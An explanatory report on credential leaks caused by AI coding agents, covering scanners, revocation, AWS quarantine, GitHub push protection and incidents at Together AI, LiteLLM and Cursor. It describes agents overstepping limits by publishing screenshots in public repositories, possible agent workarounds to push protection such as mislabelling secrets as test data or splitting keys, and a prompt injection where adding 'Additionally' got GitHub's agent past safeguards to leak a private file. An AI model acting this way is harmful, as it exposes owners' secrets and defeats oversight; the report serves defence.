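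Scanning detected the leaked credential but did not prevent the theft. Reverting a commit normally leaves the credential readable in the repository's history, so only revoking the credential ends access to the store. Faisal mentions the detection and the revert but doesn't say when Together AI revoked the credential.

The company did not disclose when the agent committed the credential, when scanning detected it, when the company reverted the commit or when the outsider downloaded the prompts. The published dates only place the download between 14 July, when customers sent the last main batch of prompts, and the disclosure on 21 November. The published information does not show whether detection or revocation was too slow. For example, the outsider may have come eight minutes after the leak while the scanner needed an hour, or the scanner may have raised the alarm within a minute while the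 credential kept working for a day.

Some of the missing times may be recorded outside the company. Dragos logs every attempt to use its AWS decoys, so if any of the five were AWS keys, it has a record of when the outsider tested them. GitHub's public record of activity may also show when the agent pushed the commit. Because the download must have come before the test, the time from push to test would be an upper limit on the time from push to download.

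Most of this account rests on the company's disclosure alone. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* gives the same sequence, but it draws on the same disclosure. The tests of the five decoys are the only step that someone outside the company could have observed.

A Together AI customer whose agent had included a database password in a prompt in July had published nothing, but the outsider had that password as soon as they downloaded the samples. The customer had no way of finding out until Together AI got in touch. One leaked credential can therefore expose many other owners' credentials at once, and the time those owners have to respond begins before they know about the leak.

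### Which of these mistakes are new

Most of the mistakes behind these leaks are older than coding agents. People were writing keys into configuration files and copying them from setup guides long before MCP existed. The key in an agent's instruction file resembles the 58 credentials that Meli and colleagues found in .gitignore files, because in both cases a developer misjudged what a file was for. The Together AI leak also began with a commit that an employee could have made by mistake. Faisal doesn't mention whether a person looked at the commit before it was published.

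Coding agents can increase leaks by increasing the amount of code committed. December 2025's rate of 13 secrets per thousand commits was no worse than the rate for people, but at that rate the 2.16 million commits marked as Claude Code's that month would have leaked about 28,000 secrets. Not all of these are additional, because some of the commits replaced ones that developers would otherwise have written themselves. But a developer who makes three times as many commits with an agent, and leaks at the same rate per commit, leaks three times as many secrets, which a company would miss if it compared only rates.

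Agents also leave credentials where the owner isn't looking. GitGuardian notes that employees have long used personal accounts for company work. Those employees knew that the repositories existed, but the manufacturer's developer, who had asked for a check of a billing screen, may not have known that the result was public. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" in Claude Code may likewise not have known that it saved a password. An owner who doesn't know about a copy can't search it and won't think to revoke the key.

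Agents also differ from people in how they repeat mistakes. A person who has leaked a password and had to replace it will probably be more careful afterwards. An agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one, so NordLayer's assistant could make the same mistake over ten sessions. When agents do save what worked, a bad method can spread through a company within days, as the screenshot skill did at the software vendor. Good instructions can spread the same way, so the owner can correct many agents at once if somebody notices the mistake.

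How bad a leak becomes may depend most on the agent's access. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) points out that US security agencies define an insider threat by a person's access rather than their intentions, and that agents now have such access. A coding agent normally runs with the developer's permissions, so it can open any file the developer can.

Data stolen by the Shai-Hulud malware gives an idea of how many credentials an agent could find on one machine. The malware spread through npm packages in late 2025 and collected credentials from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian examined the data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, so the figures don't describe a typical laptop. But an agent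 looking for a missing setting on such a machine has many chances to read a credential unrelated to its task.

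## Detecting and revoking leaked credentials: what is known to work

Together AI's scanner found the credential that a coding agent had published, but an outsider downloaded the prompts anyway. Many other leaked credentials never set off an alert.

### How scanners recognise a credential

Most scanners first look for the recognisable formats that many issuers give their keys. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* advises issuers to give their keys a unique prefix, random characters and a 32-bit checksum, a short code calculated from the rest of the key. A scanner can recalculate the checksum, and a random string will pass only about once in four billion tries.

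Passwords have no fixed format, so scanners look for nearby words that suggest one, which leads to both false alarms and missed credentials. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) found that one tool looked for names ending in "key" or "token". It reported placeholders such as "testkey" and missed real credentials where the word appeared elsewhere. Another tool skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most secrets.

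Randomness tests can find credentials that fit no known pattern by reporting any string with high Shannon entropy. But entropy depends only on how often each character appears, not on the order, so readable text can score as high as a random string. TruffleHog scored the phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString" at 4.11 and a random-looking mix of letters and digits at 4.08. Tools using these tests also reported many of Git's own commit hashes as secrets.

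A scanner can settle many doubtful cases by checking with the issuer whether the credential works. A positive result is close to proof, but a credential without one may still work, because many credentials can't be tested and the scanner may have found only half of a two-part one. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports that a team responding only to confirmed credentials would miss nearly half of the critical ones.

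### How accurate the tools were in 2023

Basak and colleagues ran nine tools on 818 public repositories in which researchers had labelled 97,479 suspicious strings by hand. Of these, 15,084 were real secrets, or 4,457 after removing repeats. Precision is the share of a tool's alerts that point to real secrets, and recall is the share of the real secrets that the tool finds. Five of the tools scored as follows, with each distinct secret counted once for recall.

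| Tool | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

None of the other four exceeded 25% precision or 48% recall.

A scanner with low precision produces far more alerts than people will read. SpectralOps produced about 324 alerts for every correct one, and a developer who spent ten seconds on each alert would need some 4,300 hours to check them all. One developer interviewed by Krause and colleagues complained that a scanner mostly warned about strings that were supposed to be in the code.

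GitHub's scanner, by contrast, rarely raised a false alarm but found only 36% of the secrets. Even that figure may be too high. The study credited the scanner's 1,292 correct alerts with finding 1,606 distinct secrets, probably because its approximate text matching linked some alerts to several similar secrets.

The recall figure for Gitleaks is probably also too high. *RiskHarvester* (Basak, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with the same number of repositories and labelled strings, which researchers had extracted using TruffleHog and Gitleaks. If both studies used the same collection, the test was unlikely to include secrets that neither tool could detect. That favours those two tools and makes every recall figure higher than it would be on all the secrets in real code.

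The tools also found different kinds of secrets. TruffleHog caught 98% of the database and server addresses that contained secrets but only 17% of the passwords, while Gitleaks caught 41% of the addresses and 85% of the passwords. Running both would therefore help more than either tool's score suggests. All these tools have changed since early 2023, so the ranking is out of date, but the trade-off between missed secrets and false alarms remains.

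### Detection with language models

Researchers have begun to build detectors from language models, which can read a string in its context. In *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, Biringa and Kul (2025) used two old and small models, BERT and GPT-2, to turn each string into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar strings got similar lists. They then trained a second program to sort the lists into eight categories, such as passwords and private keys. This beat the best earlier method by 13% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The models are small enough to run automatically on every change to a project. But none of the eight categories is for harmless text, so the gain may not mean fewer false alarms in ordinary code.

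Microsoft built Secret Finder to detect credentials in emails, chats and documents, where people share them in formats that pattern-based scanners miss. *Introducing Secret Finder* (Chen, 2026) reports that in a test with only Azure storage credentials, Secret Finder found all of them and pattern-based scanners found about 40%. In a harder test, Secret Finder found 98.33% of the credentials with no false alarms, but Chen gives no result for pattern-based scanners. The article also says that these scanners found about 40% of the credentials in the harder test, which its more detailed results don't support.

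Microsoft also generated the test material itself, and real messages may be harder for the tool. A reader tried it on a short message containing a password-like string and a note that the string went with an earlier email, which is how people often send passwords. The tool found nothing. Chen replied that this was expected because the message didn't say what the string was for. So a detector that relies on context can miss a bare password, just as pattern matching misses a credential with an unfamiliar format. Chen also says the tool can find credentials in screenshots, but the published tests covered only emails, chats, notes and documents.

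No published test compares these newer detectors with the older tools on the same real repositories. The newer detectors probably do find more passwords, which are the credentials that pattern matching detects least well.

### What happens to a token that GitHub recognises

GitHub passes many of the credentials it finds to the companies that issued them. Suppose a developer pushes a token from the payments company Highnote to a public repository. GitHub's scanner, which runs on all public repositories and public npm packages, matches it against a pattern that Highnote has supplied. GitHub then sends Highnote's server the token, its type, the file's URL and the type of source it appeared in, such as a commit or a comment. According to GitHub (2023), Highnote revokes the token and helps the customer create a new one.

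Other partners let the customer decide whether to revoke a leaked credential. Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages and joined the programme in 2026, notifies the customer and leaves revocation to them. According to GitHub, Zuplo, which manages access to APIs, lets each customer choose between an email and automatic revocation.

Partners do not have to revoke leaked credentials. Under the terms that GitHub (2026) introduced on 17 March, a partner's server has 15 seconds to confirm receipt of a notice, but the partner has no deadline for acting on it. The partner may then check the credential, revoke or quarantine it, and notify the owner. GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* says the partner decides what to do based on the risk to itself and to the customer. Krause and colleagues write that partners automatically revoke valid tokens, but partners do so only if they choose to.

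In a private repository with scanning switched on, GitHub alerts the administrators and the person who committed the credential, but leaves it to them to revoke it.

Outsiders can't tell how well the partner programme works. Hutchings (2019) wrote that GitHub received no data from partners on how many of the reported tokens were genuine. The 2026 terms let partners send such data, including how long they took to deal with each notice, but don't require it. GitHub may therefore know some issuers' response times, which would help customers choose between issuers if they were published.

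GitLab has a similar system that immediately revokes leaked GitLab access tokens and notifies AWS and Google about leaked credentials for their services. However, GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets* lists the feature only for Ultimate, a paid subscription.

### AWS's quarantine

AWS restricts an exposed key but leaves it working. AWS says it does this to reduce the risk without disrupting customers' production systems. It attaches a quarantine policy, a list of forbidden actions, to the key's user account. It then opens a support case, emails the account's security contact and posts a notice in the customer's dashboard. Customers can connect these notices to their own software, so a program could deactivate the key before anyone reads the email.

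The current policy, which AWS last edited in March 2026, blocks the actions thieves have most often used to run up bills. A quarantined user can't start servers directly or run AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service. The user also can't create new access keys that would outlast the leaked one.

The policy's stated aim is to leave existing resources unaffected, but it blocks reading files from Amazon's S3 storage, so a website that uses the leaked key to fetch its images from S3 would stop showing them. The policy also prevents the user from deactivating or deleting access keys. This stops an intruder from locking the owner out, but it means that an automated response running with the leaked key can't revoke that key, and the owner needs a separate account to do so.

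An intruder can still do a lot with a quarantined key. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* summarises a critique by the cloud economist Corey Quinn, who points out that such a key can still take on other roles in the account, run commands on existing servers and delete the audit log. An intruder could also fill a customer's storage and lock the files so that nobody can remove them without closing the whole account. These actions work only if the key already had the necessary permissions, and The Next Web notes that Quinn was reading a published policy, not demonstrating an attack. But anyone can check his examples against AWS's list of blocked actions, which also omits Secrets Manager, the AWS service that stores passwords and keys. The thieves in Dragos's experiment searched AWS's credential stores, which this policy would not have prevented.

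The quarantine probably doesn't work on root keys, which have full control of an account. AWS attaches the policy to users, groups and roles, and Truffle Security points out that nobody can restrict a root key's permissions. About one in six of the 64,024 leaked AWS keys the company had collected were root keys.

### How quickly AWS reacts

AWS can respond within seconds if somebody tells it about the leak. In an experiment described on ramimac.me, McCarthy first published an AWS key on GitLab with the free settings, and neither GitLab nor AWS reacted for a week. McCarthy then switched on GitLab's detection during a trial of the paid subscription and published a key. The quarantine came 22 seconds later, and the email five seconds after that.

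A notice within 22 seconds would arrive before most of the outsiders in the decoy experiments acted. McCarthy writes that GitHub delays its public activity feed to give its own detection a chance to act before attackers do. But the 22-second figure comes from a single trial, and Comparitech's fastest attacker tried to start servers within a minute, so a slightly slower notice could have come too late.

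Earlier testers also disagreed about AWS's response. The title of Chris Farris's 2023 experiment, which McCarthy lists, called the response to leaked keys consistently inconsistent. Titles by Tibor Hercz and Vijay Gawte that year were about how AWS minimises the damage. McCarthy's two trials suggest that results differ partly because AWS reacts quickly to leaks in places that report to it and may never notice the others. GitHub scans public code by default, GitLab charges for its automatic response, and a web server or chat channel may have no scanner at all.

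Even a fast warning can fail to reach a person. In *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* (adamj.eu), the developer Adam Johnson describes a 2019 workshop where he handed out temporary AWS keys. One participant pushed theirs to a public repository, and AWS phoned Johnson within minutes. He was listening to a conference talk, didn't recognise the number and didn't answer. The leak did no harm, because the key could only redeploy a practice application and he had already removed everything from the workshop.

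Many owners never respond. Of the 929 quarantined users that Truffle Security found with working keys, 112 still had the original version of the policy, which AWS stopped applying in 2023. Their owners had received a warning at least three years earlier. AWS says it hasn't edited that version since creating it in August 2020, so these users also lack any protection added to later versions.

The sample left out owners who had revoked a key after a warning, and Truffle Security couldn't read most users' policies. So the finding that only 12% of the active users were in quarantine doesn't mean that AWS misses 88% of leaks.

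### What owners do after an alert

When Krause and colleagues asked 109 developers how they deal with a leaked credential, only 54.1% mentioned renewing or revoking it. Some gave more than one answer; 17.4% mentioned cleaning the repository's history and 11% mentioned removing the credential from the current code, neither of which stops the credential from working. Respondents who had never experienced a leak described what somebody else had done or what they would do themselves, so the survey measures knowledge at least as much as behaviour.

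The researchers also interviewed 14 developers who had experienced a leak. Ten had revoked or replaced the credential, and three had done neither. The sample is small, and careless owners may be underrepresented because the participants volunteered. When Demir and colleagues contacted owners who hadn't volunteered for a study, only about a quarter of the valid credentials had stopped working two weeks later.

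Some of the delay came before the owner knew about the leak. GitHub notified seven of the 14 developers, and in two cases it also triggered the revocation. Four noticed the leak by chance, and two heard about it from strangers. Three said they discovered the leak only weeks after GitHub's notification, so an alert that arrives in seconds doesn't guarantee a response on the same day.

Five of the developers also called the response cumbersome, and four had to follow a procedure they had never used before. Three struggled to work out what the leak might have led to, and one was still bothered by not knowing for certain whether anyone had misused the credentials. Fear of blame may add to the delay. A survey respondent described a project leader who removed the whole team after a leak, and Krause and colleagues warn that such punishments could discourage people from reporting future leaks.

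*RiskHarvester* (Basak et al.) cites earlier research in which developers ignored alerts because of false alarms, time pressure and technical difficulties. The paper's tool ranks leaked database passwords by multiplying the value of the data by the ease of reaching it. If the data is worth 40 points, the password scores 4,000 when anyone can reach the database online (100 points) and 40 when the database is on an isolated machine (1 point). In a survey of 52 developers, 86% put the secrets with higher scores first. Such a ranking is useful for a backlog of old leaks but helps less with a key that has just appeared on GitHub, because an outsider may try the key before anyone has ranked it.

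### Why owners are afraid to revoke

Revoking a key stops every system that uses it, and the owner may not know which systems those are. *Why Is Credential Rotation So Hard?* (McDaniel, 2026) follows a leaked production key with copies in the code, a configuration file, an automated build process, a password vault and a Jira ticket. Three teams need three days to replace it by hand, but with a complete inventory of where the key is used, the job takes hours. McDaniel tells the story twice with different endings, so these times are illustrations and not measurements. The story also shows why a team might hesitate to revoke a key. If they miss the copy in the build process, the next software release fails and everybody can see who caused it, while leaving the leaked key active may have no visible consequence for months.

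*Credential Rotation Blast Radius* (McDaniel, 2026) has a checklist of eight questions for owners who fear an outage, including who uses the credential, where the copies are and how to undo the change. These are sensible questions to answer before a leak, but working through all of them afterwards would delay revocation during the minutes when it matters most.

Preparation seems to make replacement safer. GitGuardian's *Rotating 1,000 Service Account Passwords With Zero Outages* (2026) is a guest author's account of a team that replaced more than 1,000 credentials across over 150 applications without interrupting any of them. The team made an inventory first, replaced the credentials last and kept a way to reverse each change. The case shows that replacing a credential doesn't have to cause an outage. But the work was planned and no intruder was waiting, so it doesn't show that a team could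 do the same in ten minutes.

GitGuardian published all three accounts and sells software for finding and tracking credentials, so it benefits if readers conclude that they need an inventory. There is little independent evidence on how often fear of an outage delays revocation. The fear has some basis, since some respondents to Krause and colleagues' survey reported that a leak had led to downtime.

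### The dispute over rotation

Clutch's and GitGuardian's advice about rotation doesn't conflict, because they are discussing different kinds. Clutch says that replacing credentials on a fixed schedule, such as every 30, 90 or 120 days, creates a false sense of security, as the Journal of Cyber Policy reports. In McDaniel's sponsored article on Help Net Security, GitGuardian promotes automated rotation, in which software replaces a credential because somebody has found it in public.

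Clutch is right that replacing keys on a schedule is too slow when attackers act within minutes. If a key replaced every 90 days leaks at a random moment, it will keep working for another 45 days on average. In Codatus's experiment, most first attempts came after about eight minutes. A 90-day schedule has a one in 16,200 chance of replacing the key within those eight minutes, and even an hourly schedule has only about a 13% chance.

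Replacing keys on a schedule is more useful against leaks that nobody notices. Truffle Security could see the creation dates of 2,903 live AWS keys, and only 25 were less than 30 days old. If the owners had replaced and revoked their keys every month, the other 2,878 would have stopped working. That would have protected the owners from anyone who found a key after it was revoked, such as an AI agent searching old repositories, but not from a thief who used it within an hour of the leak.

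In either case, rotation helps only if the owner switches off the old key. In the same sample, 398 users had a newer key alongside the leaked one. Some of their owners may have created the newer key as a replacement and never switched off the leaked one.

Each company's advice suits its products. Clutch sells software for managing the credentials that programs use, and its attack on scheduled rotation is an argument for replacing older practices. GitGuardian sells leak detection and recommends a response that begins with detection. The two positions are still compatible, because an owner can replace keys on a schedule to limit the damage from unnoticed leaks and also revoke a key immediately on learning that it is public. Few developers seem to replace keys on a schedule. Only six of the 109 in Krause and colleagues' survey mentioned regular rotation or short-lived credentials.

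### What automatic revocation costs

Automatic revocation is faster than waiting for a person to act, but it can stop a system that customers depend on. Whether it is worth that risk depends on the credential and where it leaked. Suppose that revoking a key has a 20% chance of causing a $10,000 outage, and that leaving it active for three days while the team looks for copies has a 10% chance of leading to a $100,000 theft. Revoking costs $2,000 on average and waiting costs $10,000. If the key had leaked only into a private chat and the chance of theft were 1%, waiting would cost $1,000 on average, so it would be the better choice.

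For most leaked AWS keys, the chance that revocation would cause an outage is probably much lower than 20%, since the typical key seems to belong to an abandoned experiment. AWS's concern about production systems applies to a minority of accounts. AWS could revoke keys that no program has used for months and keep the quarantine for the rest. It would have to ignore the calls that outsiders make to test leaked keys, which would otherwise make abandoned keys appear to be in use.

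False alarms cause less trouble when GitHub reports strings to the issuer than in an ordinary scan, because the issuer can check each string against its own records and ignore placeholders. The more serious mistake is to revoke a working key that its owner published on purpose, such as a Google Maps key on a web page. To avoid this, the issuer would have to know what the key can do before deciding whether to revoke it.

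If an issuer trusted every leak report that claimed to come from GitHub, anyone could flood it with guessed keys or report a stolen key to cause an outage. GitHub therefore signs its reports cryptographically, and the 2026 terms require partners to verify each signature. A thief can still cause an outage for a key's owner by posting the stolen key in a public repository, which makes GitHub send a genuine report, but the thief then loses access too.

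## Preventing leaks and limiting what a leaked credential can do

An owner can block a credential from being published, or restrict it so that a thief can do little with it. Several measurements show how well blocking works on GitHub. The evidence for restrictions comes mostly from attacks in which they were missing.

### Checks before the code is public

The earliest check in Git is the pre-commit hook, a program that runs before Git saves a commit and can cancel it. If the hook scans for credentials, a key it recognises never enters the project's history, and the developer only has to delete a line. But developers have to install the hook on their own machines, and Git lets them skip it.

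Push protection runs on GitHub's servers, so it also covers developers who haven't installed anything. GitHub searches the incoming commits and refuses the push if it recognises a credential, which at that point is still only on the developer's machine. The developer then has to change the commit that introduced the key, not just delete the key in a later commit, and push again.

Coding agents need an even earlier check, because they can send a credential to a model provider without committing anything. GitGuardian (2026) says its hooks for Claude Code, Cursor and other agents scan each prompt before it reaches the model, and check each command and file read before the agent carries it out. If a hook finds a credential, it blocks the step and reports the finding to the agent, which can then try another approach.

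GitHub built a similar check into its MCP server, the service agents use to work with GitHub. According to GitHub documentation quoted in Cantina's *How to catch secret leaks in AI coding workflows before commit*, the check also stops an agent from putting a secret in an issue, GitHub's form of bug report. *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March* quotes the analyst Mitch Ashley, who argues that checks at or after the commit can't keep pace with agents that write code quickly. That is true of alerts, which people have to read, but less true of push protection, which blocks the push however fast the agent works.

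No published study measures how many leaks these checks inside the agent's session prevent.

### What push protection has achieved

GitHub switched push protection on by default for public repositories on 29 February 2024. Truffle Security scanned public GitHub code and compared the number of live credentials per million files before and after that date. The rate fell by 53% for the credential types that push protection recognises, according to the Japanese news report *GitHub 公開 リポジトリで54万3,699件の有効な認証情報が露出* (三村, 2026).

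The overall rate was still highest in 2025. Survivorship bias may explain much of the rise, but types that GitHub doesn't block probably also became more common. 51.8% of all the live credentials were in a form that GitHub's default settings for public repositories don't block.

GitHub blocks more than 200 types of token from over 180 companies, including Google Cloud service account credentials, the largest group of live credentials (69,041). It classes database addresses and private keys as generic, and blocks them only if an organisation switches that on. The second-largest group, 51,067 MongoDB database addresses, falls into this generic class.

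Google API keys are the third largest group, and GitHub deliberately doesn't block them because a scanner that checks only the format can't distinguish a harmless Google Maps key from a key for Google's Gemini models, which a stranger can use to run up a bill. Blocking both would stop many developers from publishing Maps keys, which are meant to be public. 三村 lists 31,374 working Gemini keys in Truffle Security's results. Google could solve the scanning problem by giving new Gemini keys their own prefix.

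Truffle Security also counted 199,843 live credentials that leaked after the block became the default. They were between 11 and 29 months old when the company tested them, so its statement that they still worked more than two years later can be true only of the oldest. Some may have leaked before the block existed, because the scan dates each leak by the last change to its file.

The comparison shows that live credentials of the recognised types became rarer, but push protection may not be the only cause. GitHub also reports leaked credentials of many of these types to the companies that issued them. If those companies began revoking more of them automatically, fewer would still have been live in July 2026, even if developers had published as many as before. Developers may also have moved to services that use other kinds of keys.

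Other problems with the comparison would make the block look weaker than it is. Newer leaks have had less time to drop out of the count. Users had also been able to switch the block on themselves since August 2023, according to GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024), so it already protected some of the code in the "before" period. A drop of about half is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

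GitHub's own figures are less favourable because they include more types of secret. *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that push protection blocks about 30% of the new secrets GitHub detects, and that GitHub finds the other 70% only after they are exposed. The two results are compatible. If 57 of every 100 secrets that developers try to push are of a recognised type, and push protection blocks 53% of those, it blocks about 30 of the 100. The share of all secrets it blocks must be lower, because GitHub can't count the ones it never detects.

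Blocking a push that contains a secret spares the owner from having to revoke it later, which is often very slow. GitHub puts the average time for manual revocation at around 40 days, with about one secret in five taking more than 90. That average can't include secrets that were never revoked.

Pogorelec also reports that the number of public pushes GitHub screened grew by a factor of 2.84 between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, while the number containing a recognised credential grew by a factor of 2.59. GitHub found no statistically detectable trend in the share of pushes with a secret. Agents wrote a growing part of the code in those two years, so they can't have made the average push much more likely to contain a secret unless people became more careful at the same time. That remains possible, because the figures don't separate agents' pushes from people's.

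GitHub is extending the block to passwords without a fixed format. A small language model uses the surrounding code to classify whether a string is a secret, and GitHub expects this to more than double the number of secrets it can block. If the share of detected secrets it blocks rose from 30% to 60%, 40% would still not be blocked. GitHub planned to offer the new check to paying organisations from late October 2026, so a hobby project would not get it by default. Users of Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, will be able to run the same check themselves before a push.

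### When an agent meets the block

Push protection sometimes blocks harmless strings, so developers can override it. According to GitHub's *About delegated bypass for push protection*, users with write access can push a secret if they give a reason, but an organisation can limit this to chosen people and have them review everyone else's requests.

git.cynarski.dev's *Push protection*, a guide written for Copilot, says that to override a blocked push from the command line, the developer has to open a web page, click a button to allow the secret and push again within three hours. An agent that works only on the command line can't do this without help. But the guide also says that a program whose upload through GitHub's API is refused can repeat the request with a reason included. An agent could do that in a second, using the developer's access.

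The reason given for an override determines who hears about it. GitGuardian's *GitHub push protection* describes an alert, an entry in the audit log and an email. However, scriptagc.wasmer.app's *About push protection from the command line*, a copy of GitHub's documentation, says that GitHub closes the alert and notifies nobody if the user marks the secret as a false alarm or as test data. An agent that finds a database password in a folder called "tests" might wrongly report it as test data, and the password would then become public without a warning to anybody. According to git.cynarski.dev, GitHub asks for no reason and raises no alert in a public repository that relies only on the user's personal push protection.

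Some organisations may have unintentionally turned off push protection for their coding agents. GitHub's *Delegated bypass* recommends exempting trusted automation, such as service accounts that push often. Push protection then skips all commits from those accounts, including commits by a coding agent that runs under one.

It is safer to give the agent its own account, without the right to override, and have a person review its requests. According to git.cynarski.dev, the reviewer sees the secret, the commit and the request's comment. Approval also covers future commits with the same secret, so a careless approval has a lasting effect. A slow review does little harm, because the credential stays private while the request is pending. The request expires after seven days.

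An agent might also get around the block without overriding it. The agents that Glow Labs studied couldn't attach screenshots to a private repository, so they created public ones. Similarly, an agent whose push is blocked might split the key in two or upload the file to another site. Or it might remove the key, as the error message suggests. Nobody has published figures on how often agents work around the block or remove the key.

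### Making a leaked credential worth less

Suppose a coding agent updates a shop's website several times a day. The site's files are in a cloud storage folder, and the customers' orders are in a database in the same cloud account. The quickest setup is to give the agent a permanent administrator key in a .env file. If the agent commits that file, whoever finds the key can read the orders, rent servers and create more keys.

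The shop could start with **narrow permissions**. The agent only needs to upload files to one folder, so its key should allow nothing else. A thief with the key then couldn't read the database or rent servers, but could still replace the shop's pages, for example with a copy of the checkout that sends card numbers elsewhere. The agent can't do its job without that upload permission, so the shop needs other limits too.

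A **network limit** makes the cloud company accept the key only from certain addresses, such as the address of the agent's server. A stranger who copies the key from GitHub gets an error when trying to use it, even if nobody has revoked it. Okta's *LiteLLM supply chain attack* describes a stricter version, in which a token works only together with a private key held by the program that received it. (Okta sells this kind of access control.) Neither limit helps against an intruder who already controls the agent's server.

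A **spending limit** stops the account from buying services once it has spent, say, $50 in a day. This would protect the shop from a cryptocurrency miner but not from somebody who copies its orders. Spending limits are most useful for keys to AI models, where the bill is often the main damage. The shop has to check that the limit stops the spending, because some services only send a warning.

**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a thief can use a leaked one. The agent receives a new credential for each update, and each one expires after, for example, 15 minutes. But if the agent uses a permanent key to obtain them, that key can leak instead.

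**Identity-based access** replaces the permanent key with a temporary credential, so the agent's folder contains no permanent key that it could commit. The service that runs the agent signs a short statement identifying the job's repository and branch. The cloud company verifies the signature, checks the statement against a rule the shop has written, and returns the temporary credential.

People can also sign in without a stored key. FAUN.dev describes a new AWS command that gives developers temporary credentials after they log in through a browser. The version for remote machines doesn't tie the browser session to the command-line session, so a phisher could start a login and trick a developer into approving it.

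All of these methods still give the agent a secret, if only for minutes. A **broker** is a separate program that avoids this by keeping the credential and making calls for the agent. For example, when the agent asks it to upload a folder to the website, the broker checks that the request is allowed, adds the credential, sends the upload to the cloud company and returns the result. The agent can't commit the credential or put it in a prompt, because it never receives it.

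The broker has to be separate from the agent's own software, not only from the language model. In a post on a personal blog, Foma (2026) describes a flaw in the open-source agent Hermes. When a request failed, Hermes saved a copy of it to disk, including the key. The profile export left out the obvious places for secrets, such as .env files and logs, but not these saved requests, so users who exported their profile to share it exported them too. Foma found seven saved requests on one machine, each containing a key.

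A broker can also limit where each credential is sent. GitGuardian describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let a malicious repository change the address the program sent its requests to. When a developer opened the repository, Claude Code sent their Anthropic key to the attacker before the developer saw any warning. A broker that sends that key only to Anthropic would have blocked the request.

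### What went wrong at LiteLLM and Cursor

A broker holds many credentials in one place, so it attracts attackers. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting programs to AI models, ran a platform for coordinating agents that held a GitHub token so the agents could propose changes to the company's code. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how this arrangement failed.

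On 27 May 2026, somebody committed a configuration file containing the platform's master key to a public repository. The company quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token.

LiteLLM says the token was "not scoped down", and it belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, so the attacker had full control of every repository. If the token had only allowed the attacker to propose changes, someone at LiteLLM would have had to accept them.

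The attacker then stole the tokens of two engineers. LiteLLM's releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, and a stolen token could not have provided that approval. But that week the company had relaxed the rule to publish updates faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker used one engineer's token to start a release and the other's to approve it. The malicious version was available on PyPI for about an hour and 43 minutes.

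A permission that looked narrow gave an attacker access to much more at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. According to Foma, who summarises Cursor's own account, Cursor had given the AI company Fireworks a key to a shared storage folder, and the key leaked on Fireworks' side. The folder was read-only, but it held records of coding agents' sessions, and a few contained working credentials. The attacker used these to reach Cursor's internal systems and replace the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with a malicious copy. Up to 5,000 users may have received it in about eleven hours.

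A broker lets an agent do many tasks without seeing credentials, although Foma concludes that an agent has to see them to do its work and that every record of a session may therefore contain them. For tasks where the agent does have to see credentials, Foma's advice to remove them before anything is saved seems right, since somebody could copy them before a later scan finds them. Foma is a single blogger, but other users can easily check for the Hermes flaw on their own machines.

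### Misuse without a leak

An attacker who can influence an agent may not need its credentials. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Noma Labs put instructions for GitHub's AI agent in an issue on a public repository. The agent had permission to read other repositories in the organisation, and it fetched a file from a private one and posted it as a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but GitGuardian reports that adding the word "Additionally" to the instructions got past them.

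A broker might not have helped. If the shop's agent can read orders as well as upload pages, hostile text in a customer's review might cause it to publish the orders on the website. The broker would receive an ordinary upload request and carry it out. Removing the agent's access to the orders would prevent this, and the agent doesn't need that access to update the website.

Short lifetimes don't help much if an intruder acts while the credential is valid. The security company Wiz found that Amazon's coding assistant automatically started programs listed in a project's configuration file, so a malicious project could run a program with the developer's AWS access, including temporary credentials. GitGuardian notes that an attacker could use that access to create new keys that would keep working after the temporary ones expired. Temporary credentials therefore also need narrow permissions.

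### What the change costs

Some services offer only permanent keys, such as the private keys of GitHub Apps. The owner can't make such a key expire, but can put it behind a broker or, if the service allows it, restrict it to certain IP addresses.

According to The Hacker News, the main difficulty in moving older systems to keyless access is finding out what depends on the existing key, which also slows rotation. A new project with a coding agent has no existing dependencies to trace, so its owner can set up narrow, temporary access from the start with little extra work. Agents also make this work more urgent, because a permanent key in a .env file was already risky with a careful developer, and an agent may open that file whenever a setting is missing.

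No published study from 2025 or 2026 compares how often agents leak credentials, or how much damage follows, with and without these restrictions. The case for narrow permissions and brokers is based on how they work and on incidents such as LiteLLM's. There is fairly strong support for the claim that a restricted key does less harm, which is almost true by definition. There is little evidence of how many leaks a broker would prevent in practice, because developers may give the agent a key directly whenever the broker is inconvenient. Researchers could measure the broker's effect by giving agents the same tasks and harmless test keys, with and without a broker, and counting the keys that end up in commits and prompts.

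### What Together AI changed

Faisal lists four changes Together AI made after its coding agent leaked the credential to stored customer prompts. The first, and probably the most useful, is that the company is moving to credentials with narrow permissions or short lifetimes, and to keyless access where services support it. The agent was working on a public code project, and if that work didn't require the customers' prompts, a narrower credential would not have given access to them.

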